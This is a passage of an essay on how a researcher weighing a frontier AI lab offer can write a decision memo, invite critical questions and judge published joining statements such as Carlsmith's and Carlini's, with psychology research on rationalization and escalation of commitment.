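| Both employers offer the same holidays | Neither | None |

The weights may let a reader guess which way she is leaning, but without them nobody can tell whether she cares more about the commute or about speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours suggests scoring each option from one to ten on each factor, then using the total to probe one's thinking rather than to make the decision. Words like "large" are vaguer than scores, but she is less likely to try to add them up.

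### Gains, objections and conditions

The table marks two of Ruth's reasons as personal, and the memo explains them separately:

> At the lab I could pay off my debts in about a year. I have also been lonely since I moved here, and I would see two of my closest friends every day. If I turn the lab down, several people whose opinion I care about will think better of me.

Her last sentence belongs there because declining the job also has rewards. None of these reasons for choosing a job is disreputable, and 80,000 Hours tells people to be honest even about their "least noble motivations", because otherwise they may be unable to stay on the path they choose. Her readers need to know about her debts so they can ask whether she would have been as impressed by "my findings could change how the lab trains its next model" at a third of the salary.

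Then she states the strongest objection. Her first attempt is "Some people think that anyone who works at a lab is complicit." Hardly anyone who opposes joining would accept that as their argument. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a much better one. It argues that no lab has a workable way to make AI that is smarter than people reliably act as they intend. One more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even if she resists the incentives around her, and a confidentiality agreement may keep any important discovery inside the company. The labs put most of their resources into making models more capable, and nobody knows at what point the models will become catastrophically dangerous. The post concludes that all of this work is irresponsible on balance.

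Ruth puts this into her own words and sends the paragraph to someone who believes it, asking him only whether it states his argument fairly. He is a good judge of that, but he would be a poor reader of the whole memo because he already thinks she should refuse.

Ruth does not have to refute the objection. A common reply is that the lab will hire somebody else if she refuses. 80,000 Hours finds this reply weak, because an offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate. Doing it better counts in favour of joining if the work is useful, but makes things worse if the work is harmful. So Ruth can't claim to be hard to replace when she describes the good she might do and easy to replace when she describes the harm.

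After the objection, Ruth lists what would change her decision. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how you could most easily rule out your top option. She will decline the lab's offer if the lab won't confirm in writing that her team may publish evidence of serious risks, or if it moves the job to a product team. She will rule out the nonprofit if it has less than a year's funding. She can check each of these before 14 March.

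Finally, she writes down the date and her estimate that she is 70% likely to accept the lab's offer. She puts this on a separate page that her readers don't see until they have asked their questions. She records the estimate before anyone replies because she probably won't remember it accurately afterwards. If she had written 98%, she would have learned that she had more or less decided already.

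### The note she might have written instead

Suppose that Ruth had accepted the lab's offer on a Friday and written out her reasons on the Sunday. The result might have been this:

> I have accepted the lab's offer. Safety work has to happen where the models are, and the lab has more computing power than anyone outside. The team is superb, my manager has run projects like mine for years, and the lab listens to its researchers. I will learn faster there than anywhere else. The field needs careful people inside the labs. The contacts will help me whatever I do next. Some people object that working at a lab speeds up AI, but that is a lazy argument, because the lab will build its models with or without me.

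The note gives nine reasons for joining, counting the last clause, and one against. It has no neutral points, so its ratio balance index is 9/10, or 0.90. What it says may all be true, but it leaves out her debts and her friends.

Its integrative complexity score would be about 1. Under the *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, a set of worked answers for people learning to score texts, a list of reasons for a single opinion counts as one perspective, however long it is. A straw man adds nothing to the score, and a strongly stated view that dismisses all others scores 1. Ruth mentions the objection about speed, but only to call it lazy.

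Her memo has six considerations in favour of the lab, four against and two neutral, which gives 6/12, or 0.50. One passage reads:

> The best thing about the lab job is early access to its models. But the better my methods work, the easier those models are to sell, which leaves less time to study the next ones. At the nonprofit I would find problems later, but I could tell everyone about them. If the lab acts on my findings, seeing a problem three months early matters more than being free to publish it. Otherwise, I would rather find the problem late and publish.

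This would score about 5 under the guidelines for reasoning about trade-offs. Ruth recognises several considerations and explains how they affect one another. Both the value of early access and how much is lost by not publishing depend on how the lab responds. The memo doesn't reach 7, because she has no broader principle that organises these considerations.

If she had written only that the lab offers early access while the nonprofit would let her publish, she would have scored 3. The table of twelve considerations could not score higher either, because the guidelines cap a list of differences at 3, however long it is. "The lab is better, though it depends" would score 2, because it implies conditions without naming them.

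| Text | Ratio balance | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's note, after accepting | 0.90 | About 1 |
| 1989 average, after taking a stand, unknown audience | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| Ruth's memo, before deciding | 0.50 | About 5 (one passage) |
| 1989 average, before taking a stand, unknown audience | 0.75 | 2.05 |

Ruth's two texts were written to make the contrast easy to see, so they differ far more than the groups in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues did. A real applicant's texts would probably differ less. The participants had five minutes to list their thoughts, and Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, report that people generally score higher when they have planned their writing and are not in a hurry. Someone who spends a weekend on a memo and ten minutes on a note would probably score higher on the memo even if she had decided before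 writing either.

### How the numbers mislead

The commute and the unfamiliar software make Ruth's memo look more even-handed. Without them, its index would be 6/10, or 0.60. If she also left out the start date and the holidays, it would be 6/8, or 0.75. She could bring it back to 0.50 by adding trivial points of any kind, without improving her judgement.

A lopsided memo can also be right. If the nonprofit lost its main funder and could pay her for only four months, nine reasons for the lab and one against might be a fair summary. If the lab told her that she would spend her first year on a product team, that fact could outweigh everything in the lab's favour, even though the index would count it as only one consideration.

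The complexity score is harder to inflate by accident but easy to inflate on purpose. A careful passage on whether the lab's better canteen makes up for the longer commute could also earn a 5. Ordinary objections also tend to raise the score when most of a text points the other way. In the 1989 experiment, participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Those who listed more conservative thoughts usually scored higher for complexity, while listing more liberal thoughts made almost no difference. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the conservative thoughts often qualified an otherwise liberal argument, which raises the score by definition.

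Ruth is also badly placed to score her own writing. Suedfeld and colleagues describe training workshops that last up to two weeks, after which a scorer must agree closely with an expert (a correlation of .85 or 85% agreement) to qualify. For historical texts, researchers remove as much identifying information as they can, and other people score the paragraphs. Ruth knows who wrote her memo and what she meant by it. Scorers are supposed to give no credit for connections that are only in their own heads, which is very hard to do with one's own prose. Even experts can misjudge a passage. The guidelines listed one practice passage as a 3 for years before a workshop in 2000 decided that it could be a 4.

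She can still use both measures to find parts of the memo to recheck. If nearly everything in it favors one choice, she can ask whether she knows of a serious consideration that she left out. If it reads like a list, she can look for two items that affect each other, as early access and the freedom to publish do. She shouldn't set a target for either score or tell her readers what she scored.

### Striking out what doesn't matter

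Before she sends the memo, Ruth goes through the table and asks of each consideration whether learning it was untrue would change how likely she is to take the lab job. If it wouldn't, she crosses it out.

She first strikes out the start date and the holidays, since they are the same for both jobs. She also strikes out the 20-minute journey and the few months of learning new software, because she would not refuse either offer over them. Computing power takes her longer because it had seemed important. She asks the nonprofit, which says it can pay for all the computing her first-year experiments need. The lab still has more, but she has no use for the difference yet, so she strikes out computing power too.

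Five considerations now favour the lab and two favour the nonprofit, so the index has risen from 0.50 to about 0.71 (5/7). The memo is more one-sided by that measure, but it is also better, because her readers will spend their time on the seven considerations that might change her mind and she is less exposed to the dilution effect.

Small reasons may matter together even if none would matter alone. A longer commute, a smaller flat and less time with her family might add up to a good reason to decline, so she should test related items as a group before she crosses them out. She should also keep her personal gains in the memo, even if she feels sure they make no difference, because she is the person least able to tell and the readers can't ask about something she has deleted.

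### The exchange with readers

Ruth sends the memo to two readers ten days before her deadline. 80,000 Hours publishes a fill-in template for career plans and suggests sharing a copy with friends for comments. But if both readers comment on the same copy, the second may just agree with the first, so Ruth sends each a separate copy.

Ruth asks her readers which fact they would most want her to check, whether any of her reasons fails to support the conclusion she draws from it, what someone on either side would say she has missed, and where she is most likely to be wrong. She doesn't ask which job to take. The forum post *An easy win for hard decisions*, which recommends sharing one's reasoning in this way, lists good advice as one benefit. It also lists readers' clarifying questions, which can reveal blind spots, and Ruth can get those questions without learning which job her readers favour.

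She writes down each question in the reader's words, along with what she was able to say at the time.

| Question | Her answer at the time | What she did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the team ever delayed a release? | She had only the manager's word that it could | Asked the lab for an example, heard of one short delay, and cut the weight of "her findings could change how the lab trains its next model" from large to medium |
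| What would it cost you to leave after 18 months? | She didn't know | Found that most of her shares would come in the third and fourth years, and added this as a reason against |
| Could you move from the lab to the nonprofit later? | Yes, easily | Asked the nonprofit, which said she would have to sell her shares first |
| Would you take the lab job at the nonprofit's salary? | Yes | Wrote the next morning that she would for two years but not for four, and left the weight of the pay at large |

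The middle two questions come from problems that 80,000 Hours describes. Pay that rewards people for staying ("golden handcuffs") can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. Employers that value independence may also hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a lab. Ruth could have found both points in an hour's reading, but she didn't particularly want to look.

After the exchange she puts her probability of accepting at 55% and notes that most of the drop came from the second question. A change like this counts as a revision because it could affect what she does. Changing a weight, correcting a fact or adding a condition for declining also counts. Adding "although I recognise the risks" to a paragraph doesn't count if the rest of the memo stays the same.

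A revision can also make her more confident. If the lab had shown her three releases that it delayed because of the team's work, raising her estimate to 85% would have been just as good a response. If nothing changes, she should write down which question came closest to changing her mind and why it didn't. If her estimate falls but she can't name the question that led her to lower it, she may have lowered it only because she sensed that a reader disapproved.

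Ruth may be nervous about showing two people she respects that she wants the money, and that nervousness could help a little at this stage. In exploratory tests in the 1989 experiment, participants with more social anxiety wrote more complex thoughts when they were preparing for a partner whose views they didn't know and had not yet taken a stand. Among participants who had already taken a stand and expected a conservative partner, the more anxious wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts. Each result came from only about 40 people.

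### Signs that the memo has failed

Ruth and her readers can look for several signs that she has written a justification and called it a memo.

- Every objection has an answer in the next sentence. Some of the arguments against joining a lab are unsettled, so a writer who has dealt with all of them has probably chosen easy versions.
- It has no condition for declining, or only one that she can't check before the deadline. "I would leave if the lab became reckless" gives her no reason to refuse the offer in front of her.
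- The reasons would fit any lab. Ruth's Sunday note would need hardly any changes if she had joined a competitor with a worse safety record.
- All the facts that favour the lab come from people who work there.
- The personal gains are missing, or she has given every one of them a small weight.
- The readers' questions led only to better wording. If she has more polished answers but the same facts, weights and conditions, she has been practising her defence.
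- The only copy is one that she edited after accepting. She should keep the version she sent, with its date, and put later thoughts in a separate file. Otherwise she may improve the old reasoning a little each time she rereads it.

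## Judging the statements people have published

The public sees joining statements, and hardly ever a memo like the one Ruth sent to her two readers. People usually finish these statements after accepting the job, and sometimes after starting it, so the 1989 experiment gives reason to expect defensive bolstering in them.

A statement may still describe reasoning its author did months earlier. It may also leave out objections the author took seriously at the time, so a one-sided post is weak evidence of how its author decided.

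Statements have other uses. Gregg (2026) says he wrote *Why I joined OpenAI* to give a single answer to the dozens of people at a conference who had asked where he was going after Intel. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who went to work at OpenAI, told readers of his blog that he had signed a nondisclosure agreement and would ask for their feedback as his thoughts on AI safety developed. A statement can also put a promise on record. If someone writes that she will leave under certain conditions, her friends can ask her about them later.

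### Six questions

Someone judging a joining statement can ask:

1. When did the author write it, compared with when she decided? Anything she wrote before deciding and then left unchanged is the best evidence of how she reasoned.
2. Who did she expect to read it, and who saw it first? She may not know what the public thinks, but she has a good idea what her new employer thinks.
3. Which alternatives did she consider? Staying where she was is one, but people with lab offers usually have others.
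4. Does she state the strongest objection to joining, and leave it standing where she has no answer?
5. Does she mention what she personally gains?
6. Does she say what would make her leave? It should be something that could actually happen and that she would notice.

The questions are adapted from conditions in the experiments. No known study has checked whether people whose statements do well on these questions made better decisions. Often the author won't have answered a question, which is different from answering "no", since a person can think hard about her salary and never mention it in public.

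### When they wrote, and for whom

Four people who moved to Anthropic explained the move at very different lengths. Safety researcher Evan Hubinger announced in January 2023 that he would start there the following week, after three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind to continue his research on the security of AI models. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote thousands of words about leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI's core team, announced his move in May 2026 in a short post on X, which The Decoder quotes and paraphrases in *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*.

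All four published their statements after they had decided. Carlini comes closest to giving readers an earlier text than the post itself, because part of his post is a much shorter version of a document he had sent to colleagues. But that document explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind. He wrote a new section for the public post about what he would do next, after he had made that decision.

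Carlsmith's last day at his old job was the Friday before he published. He says he first showed the post to communications staff at both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and that he speaks only for himself. He doesn't say whether either asked for changes. The views of a new employer's communications staff are about as easy to know as any audience's, so the social contingency model would predict some conformity to them.

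He says there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause, or play an important part in, human extinction or loss of control over the future. He also calls its former secret non-disparagement agreements bad. Someone who wanted only to please Anthropic would have left these criticisms out. However, he also posted the text on forums where many readers share his fears and might have thought less of him if he hadn't mentioned them. He could predict the views of at least two audiences, and it is impossible to tell from the text how much either influenced what he wrote.

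Carlsmith's older writing is better evidence, because a sceptical reader can compare the statement with it and see whether his view of the danger became milder when he took the job. He had published his views on AI risk for years before he had any connection with the company, and he counts this as some protection against the influence of his new colleagues.

Two more statements, from people at the other large labs, offer a comparison. Gregg, an expert in computer efficiency, published his post after joining OpenAI to work on ChatGPT's performance, and said nobody had asked him to write it. Irpan's *Switching to AI Safety* (2024) describes a move within Google DeepMind. He had spent eight years on its robotics team and was already winding down his projects there when he wrote it. He did not have to decide whether to work for a lab, so his case is only partly like the engineer's.

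### What else they could have done

Carlini gives the clearest account of his alternatives. He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, starting a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post. The nonprofit had several potential funders, and much of the planning was done. He chose Anthropic partly because he thinks he is better at technical work than at advising other people, and partly because he could reverse the choice. If the job went badly, he could leave after two months without harming anyone else, whereas he would have felt bound to a nonprofit for two or three years.

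An engineer can check how well that argument fits her own case. It would be much weaker for someone who had to move her family abroad, or who, like Ruth, would receive most of her shares in the third and fourth years.

Gregg logged 26 interviews and meetings with AI companies. That gave him a lot to compare, but only among employers of the same kind. Before joining, he doubted whether ordinary people really used AI. A hairstylist told him she used ChatGPT all the time, and he had heard similar things from an estate agent, a tax accountant and a part-time beekeeper. Their enthusiasm is decent evidence that people find the product useful, but someone whose doubt was about catastrophic risk would need to ask different people.

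Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about what else he could do with his time, and that finding better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic. He declines to explain his thinking about these alternatives. People often can't discuss other opportunities in public, but readers therefore can't examine one of the main considerations in his very long statement.

Yao had the same problem when he left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributes 60% of his decision to reasons that mostly involve Anthropic's internal information, which he can't share. Readers at least know that more than half of his reasoning is missing, whereas other statements may be just as incomplete without giving a figure.

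### Objections with and without answers

Hubinger's short post included an important objection, that Anthropic was undoubtedly making its models more capable and that this did harm by increasing competition between labs. Without claiming that the harm was small, he answered that someone as pessimistic about AI as he was could reasonably favour a gamble with large possible gains, such as building advanced models to study their safety. He thought Anthropic's strategy was reasonable and said he was quite uncertain.

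Carlini's story invites the objection that he was leaving one large company for obstructing his research and joining another, and he responds to it. He had talked to people at every level of Anthropic for well over twenty hours, and they consistently told him that they shared his concern for safety. All of this evidence came from people at the company, which is the weakness Ruth found in her own list of facts. Carlini does say that one should never trust a company completely, and that other recruits might not get the assurances he got. He also mentions "real downsides" to working at frontier labs but doesn't name them, so he never raises the objection that such work speeds up AI.

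Carlsmith starts with an objection to his particular job, which would be working on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents, and improving the document would not help much with that. He gives this objection some weight but goes ahead anyway, partly because he thinks a model that follows badly chosen instructions could also be catastrophic.

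He then discusses six objections to working at a lab, or at Anthropic in particular:

- The company may do more harm than good.
- People who want to restrain AI development may do it better from outside.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on safety.
- Employees may be less free to say what they think.
- Colleagues and financial interests may change what they think.
- Outsiders may take the decision to join as an endorsement.

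He doesn't claim to refute all six. On the third, he mostly accepts that he is adding to the problem. On the first, he thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because a leading lab can do useful things, such as share evidence of danger. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he adds that the answer would not settle his decision, since he could do good work at a company that was harmful overall.

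That last remark helps anyone applying the counterfactual tests for rationalization. By his own account, Carlsmith might still join even if he lost the argument about whether Anthropic is good for the world. A critic who wants to change his mind should therefore argue about what he will personally achieve there.

Carlsmith also concedes that, in his view, no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than humans, and a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway. An applicant should be careful about borrowing this argument, because Carlsmith is discussing why a company might build such a system, not whether the lab would hire somebody else if she refused.

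Irpan reports the complaint that safety research has often made AI more capable. A method for training models on human feedback, for example, led to ChatGPT. But his reply is mostly about sincerity. He says that anyone can call safety researchers insincere or confused, that the researchers can't disprove it on the spot, and that people should judge them by what they do afterwards. He may be right, but a sincere researcher can still speed up AI, so his reply leaves most of the complaint unanswered.

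Gregg doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, and The Decoder reports nothing about it from Karpathy's post. Karpathy's new job is on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models, where, according to Axios, he will lead an effort to use Claude to speed up research on that training. This is close to what critics mean when they say that labs are accelerating AI. But someone who doesn't believe that AI may kill everyone has no inconsistency to explain, so the fourth question is fairest to people who say they do believe it.

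### Money and other gains

Irpan puts his personal reasons first and calls them boring. After eight years in robotics he wanted a change, he was curious whether he could switch fields, and he had enough of a safety net to survive failing. Later he says he shouldn't need to talk about impact to justify the move, because the problem interests him. Because he gives these reasons as well as the AI safety argument, a reader can ask how much of that argument he needed to make his decision.

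Gregg lists compensation among the factors he had to consider but says no more about it. He says more about other attractions, calling the job the opportunity of a lifetime and explaining that he had missed working on something people recognise and that a former colleague at OpenAI was encouraging him to come.

Carlini acknowledges that being able to leave an excellent job over a disagreement is a privilege, but neither he nor Hubinger mentions his own pay. Carlsmith treats his salary and his shares in the company as possible sources of bias, and says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He didn't say that he wanted the money until a reader of the original post pressed him.

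### What would make them leave

Carlini committed to one year, after which he would reconsider. He also said that if AI as general as human intelligence looked possible within two or three years, which he doubted, he should probably rethink everything. Anyone can tell when the year is up. The second condition depends on how he reads the evidence, but meeting it would clearly mean reversing a belief he had stated.

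If the job kept Carlsmith from doing roughly the public writing he wants to do, he would regard that as a strong reason to leave. Under rules he negotiated in advance, Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there, but he is free to write about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also says that if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he aspires to admit it and leave, but he doesn't promise this or say what would lead him to that conclusion.

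Irpan would reconsider if there were an AI winter, a long slump in progress and funding. That would be a reason to change fields, not to leave a particular lab because it had behaved badly.

None of the six statements includes the odds that the decision is wrong, though it is possible to estimate them. In a separate forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable put the chance that this was a terrible mistake at about 25%.

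| Who | When they published | Known first readers | Alternatives discussed | Objection to joining | Personal gain | Conditions for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | A week before starting | Not stated | None beyond his old job | More competition between labs, left standing | Not mentioned | None |
| Carlini | After choosing, before starting | Colleagues, for the part about leaving Google | Nonprofit, university | Another company may obstruct him; other downsides unnamed | Freedom to do his research; no mention of pay | One-year term; signs that general AI is near |
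| Carlsmith | After leaving his old job, before starting | Communications staff at both employers | Important to him, but details withheld | Six general ones, some left standing | Salary and shares, as risks to his judgement | Too little public writing; better work elsewhere |
| Karpathy, as The Decoder reports | On joining | Not reported | Education work, which he plans to resume | None reported | Excitement about research | None reported |
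| Gregg | After joining | Not stated | Several AI companies | Doubt about whether people use AI | Compensation (no details), recognition, a former colleague | None |
| Irpan | After changing teams | Not stated | Robotics, research on fairness | Safety work can speed up AI, partly answered | A change, curiosity, interest | An AI winter |

### How readers replied

Carlsmith's post received 137 points and 14 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum alone, according to his profile there. One commenter said it read like a full justification for refusing the job, and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to defend something he knew to be wrong. Another thought Carlsmith and the commenter just disagreed about which arguments were stronger. At one count, 16 readers had disagreed with the accusation and 3 had agreed. But 6 had disagreed with the post itself and 3 had agreed, so some readers evidently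 rejected both Carlsmith's decision and the commenter's explanation of it.

The accusation has the weakness that Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn about. A critic can't see what Carlsmith knows "deep down", and somebody who found the decision close would probably also leave a long list of objections unanswered. The same critic made a better point, one that Carlsmith can answer, when he noted that the post omits the option of working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator.

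The most productive exchange took place on LessWrong, another forum, under a copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A reader asked why Carlsmith, who would help evaluate Claude's design, felt comfortable owning shares that could lose value if he found a serious problem. Carlsmith thanked the reader for the nudge to think harder about it. He agreed the conflict of interest was real and said he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for himself. He mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He said he would accept the shares for now and might give them up later.

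People who have committed themselves are expected to bolster their position, but this reply doesn't look much like bolstering. He conceded the criticism and added selfish reasons he could have kept quiet about. By the standard Ruth used for revisions, though, he changed less than his tone suggests. After the question, he still planned to take the shares, and he named no event that would make him give them up.

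A second Anthropic employee said in the discussion that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, since he never noticed himself thinking about it when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to believe him, but he remained confident. He thought his social circle and his secure, prestigious job biased him more than his shares did. Asking for more sincerity would not resolve this disagreement, because neither of them doubted his sincerity.

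Readers on both forums asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build more powerful AI, since Carlsmith had written that such a time might come. Another reader asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of ban, was unsure what the condition about public support should mean, and might still sign.

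One critic, in a long essay on Anthropic's governance, accuses the company's leaders of dropping or quietly weakening several commitments, including an early understanding that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The essay is largely for staff and potential recruits, and one of its questions for them is whether they can write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. A reader who found the essay thorough said that parts of it undercut Carlsmith's case for Anthropic.

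Carlsmith had addressed some of the same points in a footnote. He saw some evidence that early investors believed there was a commitment about the frontier, and said that breaking one would be a reason to trust the company's other promises less. But he also thought Anthropic had at times made real sacrifices to hold back, and he distinguished breaking a promise from being sincerely reluctant and later giving way. He said he had not looked into the details of how the company weakened its safety policy. A reader choosing between him and the critic will need to examine what Anthropic's leaders said at the time, rather than rely on either man's tone.

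The other statements drew different criticism. The one question under Hubinger's post was about MIRI, and he replied that he had nothing against it but wished it would hire more people. Gregg had written that making AI data centres more efficient could help save the planet. Commenters on a technology forum suspected that he had joined for the money, and objected that if ChatGPT became cheaper to run, OpenAI would run more of it and use just as much energy.

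Gregg answered both complaints. He said that pay mattered but so did other things, and pointed to the thousands of hours he had spent writing textbooks for roughly the minimum wage. He knew the energy argument, which economists call the Jevons paradox, and said it didn't discourage him from improving efficiency. He did not show that total energy use would fall. A reader who knew the field could easily have raised this objection before he accepted the job, when the answer might have affected how much weight he gave to the environmental reason.

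Commenters can also make the next person's statement less candid. Carlsmith himself raised most of the objections that people used against him. If readers treat every doubt a person admits as proof of bad faith, someone with a job offer may reasonably conclude that it is safer to write something short and cheerful that leaves out their doubts.

### When the questions give the wrong answer

Carlsmith's statement does well on most of the six questions and Karpathy's does badly. This doesn't show that Carlsmith made the better decision, or even that he thought about it for longer.

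One reason is skill. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy, and his team at Open Philanthropy tried to write so clearly that a thoughtful person who distrusted them could find their mistakes. He would probably produce a balanced essay about any decision. Comparing a statement with the same author's other work is more informative. If a person who usually gives both sides of a question writes a wholly one-sided account of her own career move, something has changed, though she may only have wanted to write a light personal post.

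A statement can also be balanced about something other than the decision. In *On joining humans&*, tsor13 explains a move from academic research to an AI start-up (a much smaller company than the labs discussed here). The post makes four claims about how AI should develop, and tsor13 admits to being least confident about the fourth. On the decision itself, tsor13 reports being "totally sold" after hearing the company's pitch. Someone scoring the post for complexity might credit careful passages that have nothing to do with whether to take the job.

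An author may also have written what she guessed her readers would like. On forums where people admire probabilities and fair summaries of the other side, a new lab employee has an obvious reason to include them. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes a related accusation against Anthropic itself, that it attracts safety-minded recruits by publicly using words that appeal to them. If Samin is right, a worried statement by a respected employee could help recruitment more than an enthusiastic one, and the company would have little reason to discourage it. That wouldn't make the employee's worries less sincere.

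Short notices mislead in the other direction, because they can leave out the thinking behind a decision. The Decoder mentions that Karpathy had recently been very impressed by the progress of AI agents at coding, after dismissing their abilities a few months earlier. He had evidently been changing his mind about AI before he joined, but someone who read only his announcement might never learn this, because it came from other things he had said. He may also have a long private memo. The engineer could write an excellent memo in March, show it to three demanding readers, and announce her new job in May without giving any reasons.

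The questions are therefore a more reliable test of what a statement gives its readers than of how its author decided. An outsider who needs to know about the decision can ask to see something the author wrote before deciding.

### The people who said no

Public explanations of declined offers seem to be very rare. People announce new jobs and get asked about them, as Gregg was. Someone who stays where she is has no news to share, and she may also want to work with the lab later or have promised to keep what she learned in her interviews confidential.

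Published statements could badly distort the public record if people who join are more likely to explain their decision than people who decline. Suppose that 100 people with offers write careful memos, and half of them decline. If one in five of those who join publishes an explanation, and one in fifty of those who decline does, the public will see ten explanations for joining and one for declining. Anyone who counted them would think that careful people nearly always join, although the 100 were evenly divided.

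Nobody knows how many people avoid AI companies on principle. One forum commenter has a friend in San Francisco who does so and works for ordinary technology companies instead. The commenter guessed that there might easily be hundreds of people like that, but that the labs might have wanted to hire only ten of them. People who never apply don't receive offers, so they would not appear in a count of refusals either.

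The closest thing to a published refusal to join a lab is an essay from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a former team lead at OpenAI and DeepMind explains the decision to join the institute. One argument is that risky actions are easier to avoid when there are plenty of safe and useful alternatives, and that the institute can create more of them. But choosing a government institute is not the same as turning down a lab. The essay is also a joining statement itself, and it ends by inviting readers to apply to the institute. Gregg likewise tells his readers that OpenAI is hiring.

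Letters from people who have left labs don't fill the gap, because their authors once said yes.

The people who publish their reasons are also unusual among those who join. Several were well known before they moved, and some could negotiate. Carlini says he received special treatment when he asked about his freedom to do research, and Carlsmith agreed on the rules for his public writing before he started. An engineer with an ordinary offer may find their reasoning persuasive and then discover that it depended on terms she wasn't offered. She can use their statements to find objections she has missed, and ask the lab which of those terms it would put in her contract.

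## Keeping the reasons open to revision after joining

The engineer's reasons can go out of date after she joins. Her lab may change its policies or move her to other work, and AI may turn out safer or more dangerous than she expected. She would then have reason to change her mind, but a public explanation of why she joined can make that harder.

### How a published reason binds its author

People sometimes put more money or effort into a plan after it has started to fail, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Staw (1981) explains in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that a setback can lead to this because the person can still hope to recover her losses by committing more to the same plan.

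In 1979, Fox and Staw tested whether pressure from other people makes escalation worse. According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of Staw's review, business students played administrators who allocated resources to a policy. The researchers varied whether the administrator's job was secure and whether the policy met severe resistance. When the policy went badly, students were most likely to put in more resources if the job was insecure and the resistance was severe.

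These vulnerable administrators had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. According to Tetlock and colleagues, accountable participants found it harder than unaccountable ones to write off what they had already spent and admit a mistake.

The engineer would be in a similar position if she had written a public post telling doubtful friends that her lab keeps its promises, and the lab then broke one. To withdraw the claim, she would have to tell them they were right. She might find it easier to write a second post explaining why the promise had been a bad idea. Unlike a board, her friends can't sack her, but the people who can would probably be pleased with the second post.

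Readers can add to the pressure by admiring consistency. In another experiment that Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe, participants gave the highest ratings to an administrator who stuck to one course and eventually succeeded. An author who expects this kind of judgement may keep defending an old reason so that they don't look indecisive.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that compared the many causes researchers had proposed for escalation of commitment over more than 35 years. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments on sunk costs, which are costs already paid that can't be recovered. It found a large effect overall, and a stronger one in experiments about IT projects.

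Attempts to repeat particular experiments have gone less well. Staw's influential 1976 study concerned people who were personally responsible for the choice that was failing. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat it. One had mixed results, and the other, with 365 participants, found no escalation, because people invested more in the more promising projects. A third attempt, in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. So the engineer may well defend a failing reason for too long, but nobody can say with confidence how likely that is.

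In 1992, Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less when they had to justify how they made their decisions, and more when they had to answer for the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, from 2021, and records it as failed. Asking the engineer how she makes her decisions may still help her think, but it may not be enough to get her to leave a job she should leave.

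### When accountability changes later

The engineer's readers might question her closely in March and have forgotten her reasons by December. In a University of Notre Dame press release, *Does accountability always work?*, Roddel (2021) describes research by Brittany Solomon and colleagues on how "bias suppression" changes when accountability rises or falls between decisions. Bias suppression means overriding one's personal views or interests when deciding.

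Solomon and colleagues first studied the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that those who suppressed bias more were less consistent. They then looked at decisions by US Supreme Court justices that the court later revisited in a similar case. For both groups, the bias was political ideology. In two further studies, managers recalled real decisions, and participants responded to hypothetical scenarios.

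People tended to reverse their unbiased decisions when accountability fell. A manager who avoids favouring a friend while others are watching, for example, may favour him once they stop. But people tended to keep their biased decisions when accountability rose, so a manager who had favoured the friend from the start would still favour him under scrutiny.

Solomon's explanation is that people who override their own preferences imagine what would have happened if they hadn't, and regret their decision. People who follow their preferences often think they decided correctly, and an exploratory analysis suggested that pride helps keep them committed to their choice.

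Suppose the engineer's readers lead her to set a strict condition that she will leave if the lab moves her off safety research. A year later, she has lost touch with them, and her manager offers her a better-paid product role. She may now decide the condition was too strict. A colleague who took the same job for the money and showed nobody her reasons may stay satisfied with her choice even after people start asking about it.

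This is an extrapolation. The evidence on chief executives and justices is observational, so a justice who changes course may have heard a better argument. Solomon and colleagues also studied a second, similar decision, while someone who stays in a job is continuing the first one. Their findings fit more closely if the engineer turned the lab down, because she might regret it and accept the next lab's offer without telling her readers.

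### Setting up a review

The engineer can prepare for this before she publishes anything. The review covers only her reasons for joining and her conditions for leaving, not the separate and much larger question of whether her research is doing any good.

She first turns each main reason into a claim that events could contradict.

| Reason in her statement | Claim that events could contradict | Who can check it |
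| --- | --- | --- |
| "I will be doing safety research" | I spent at least half of the last three months on it | She and her manager |
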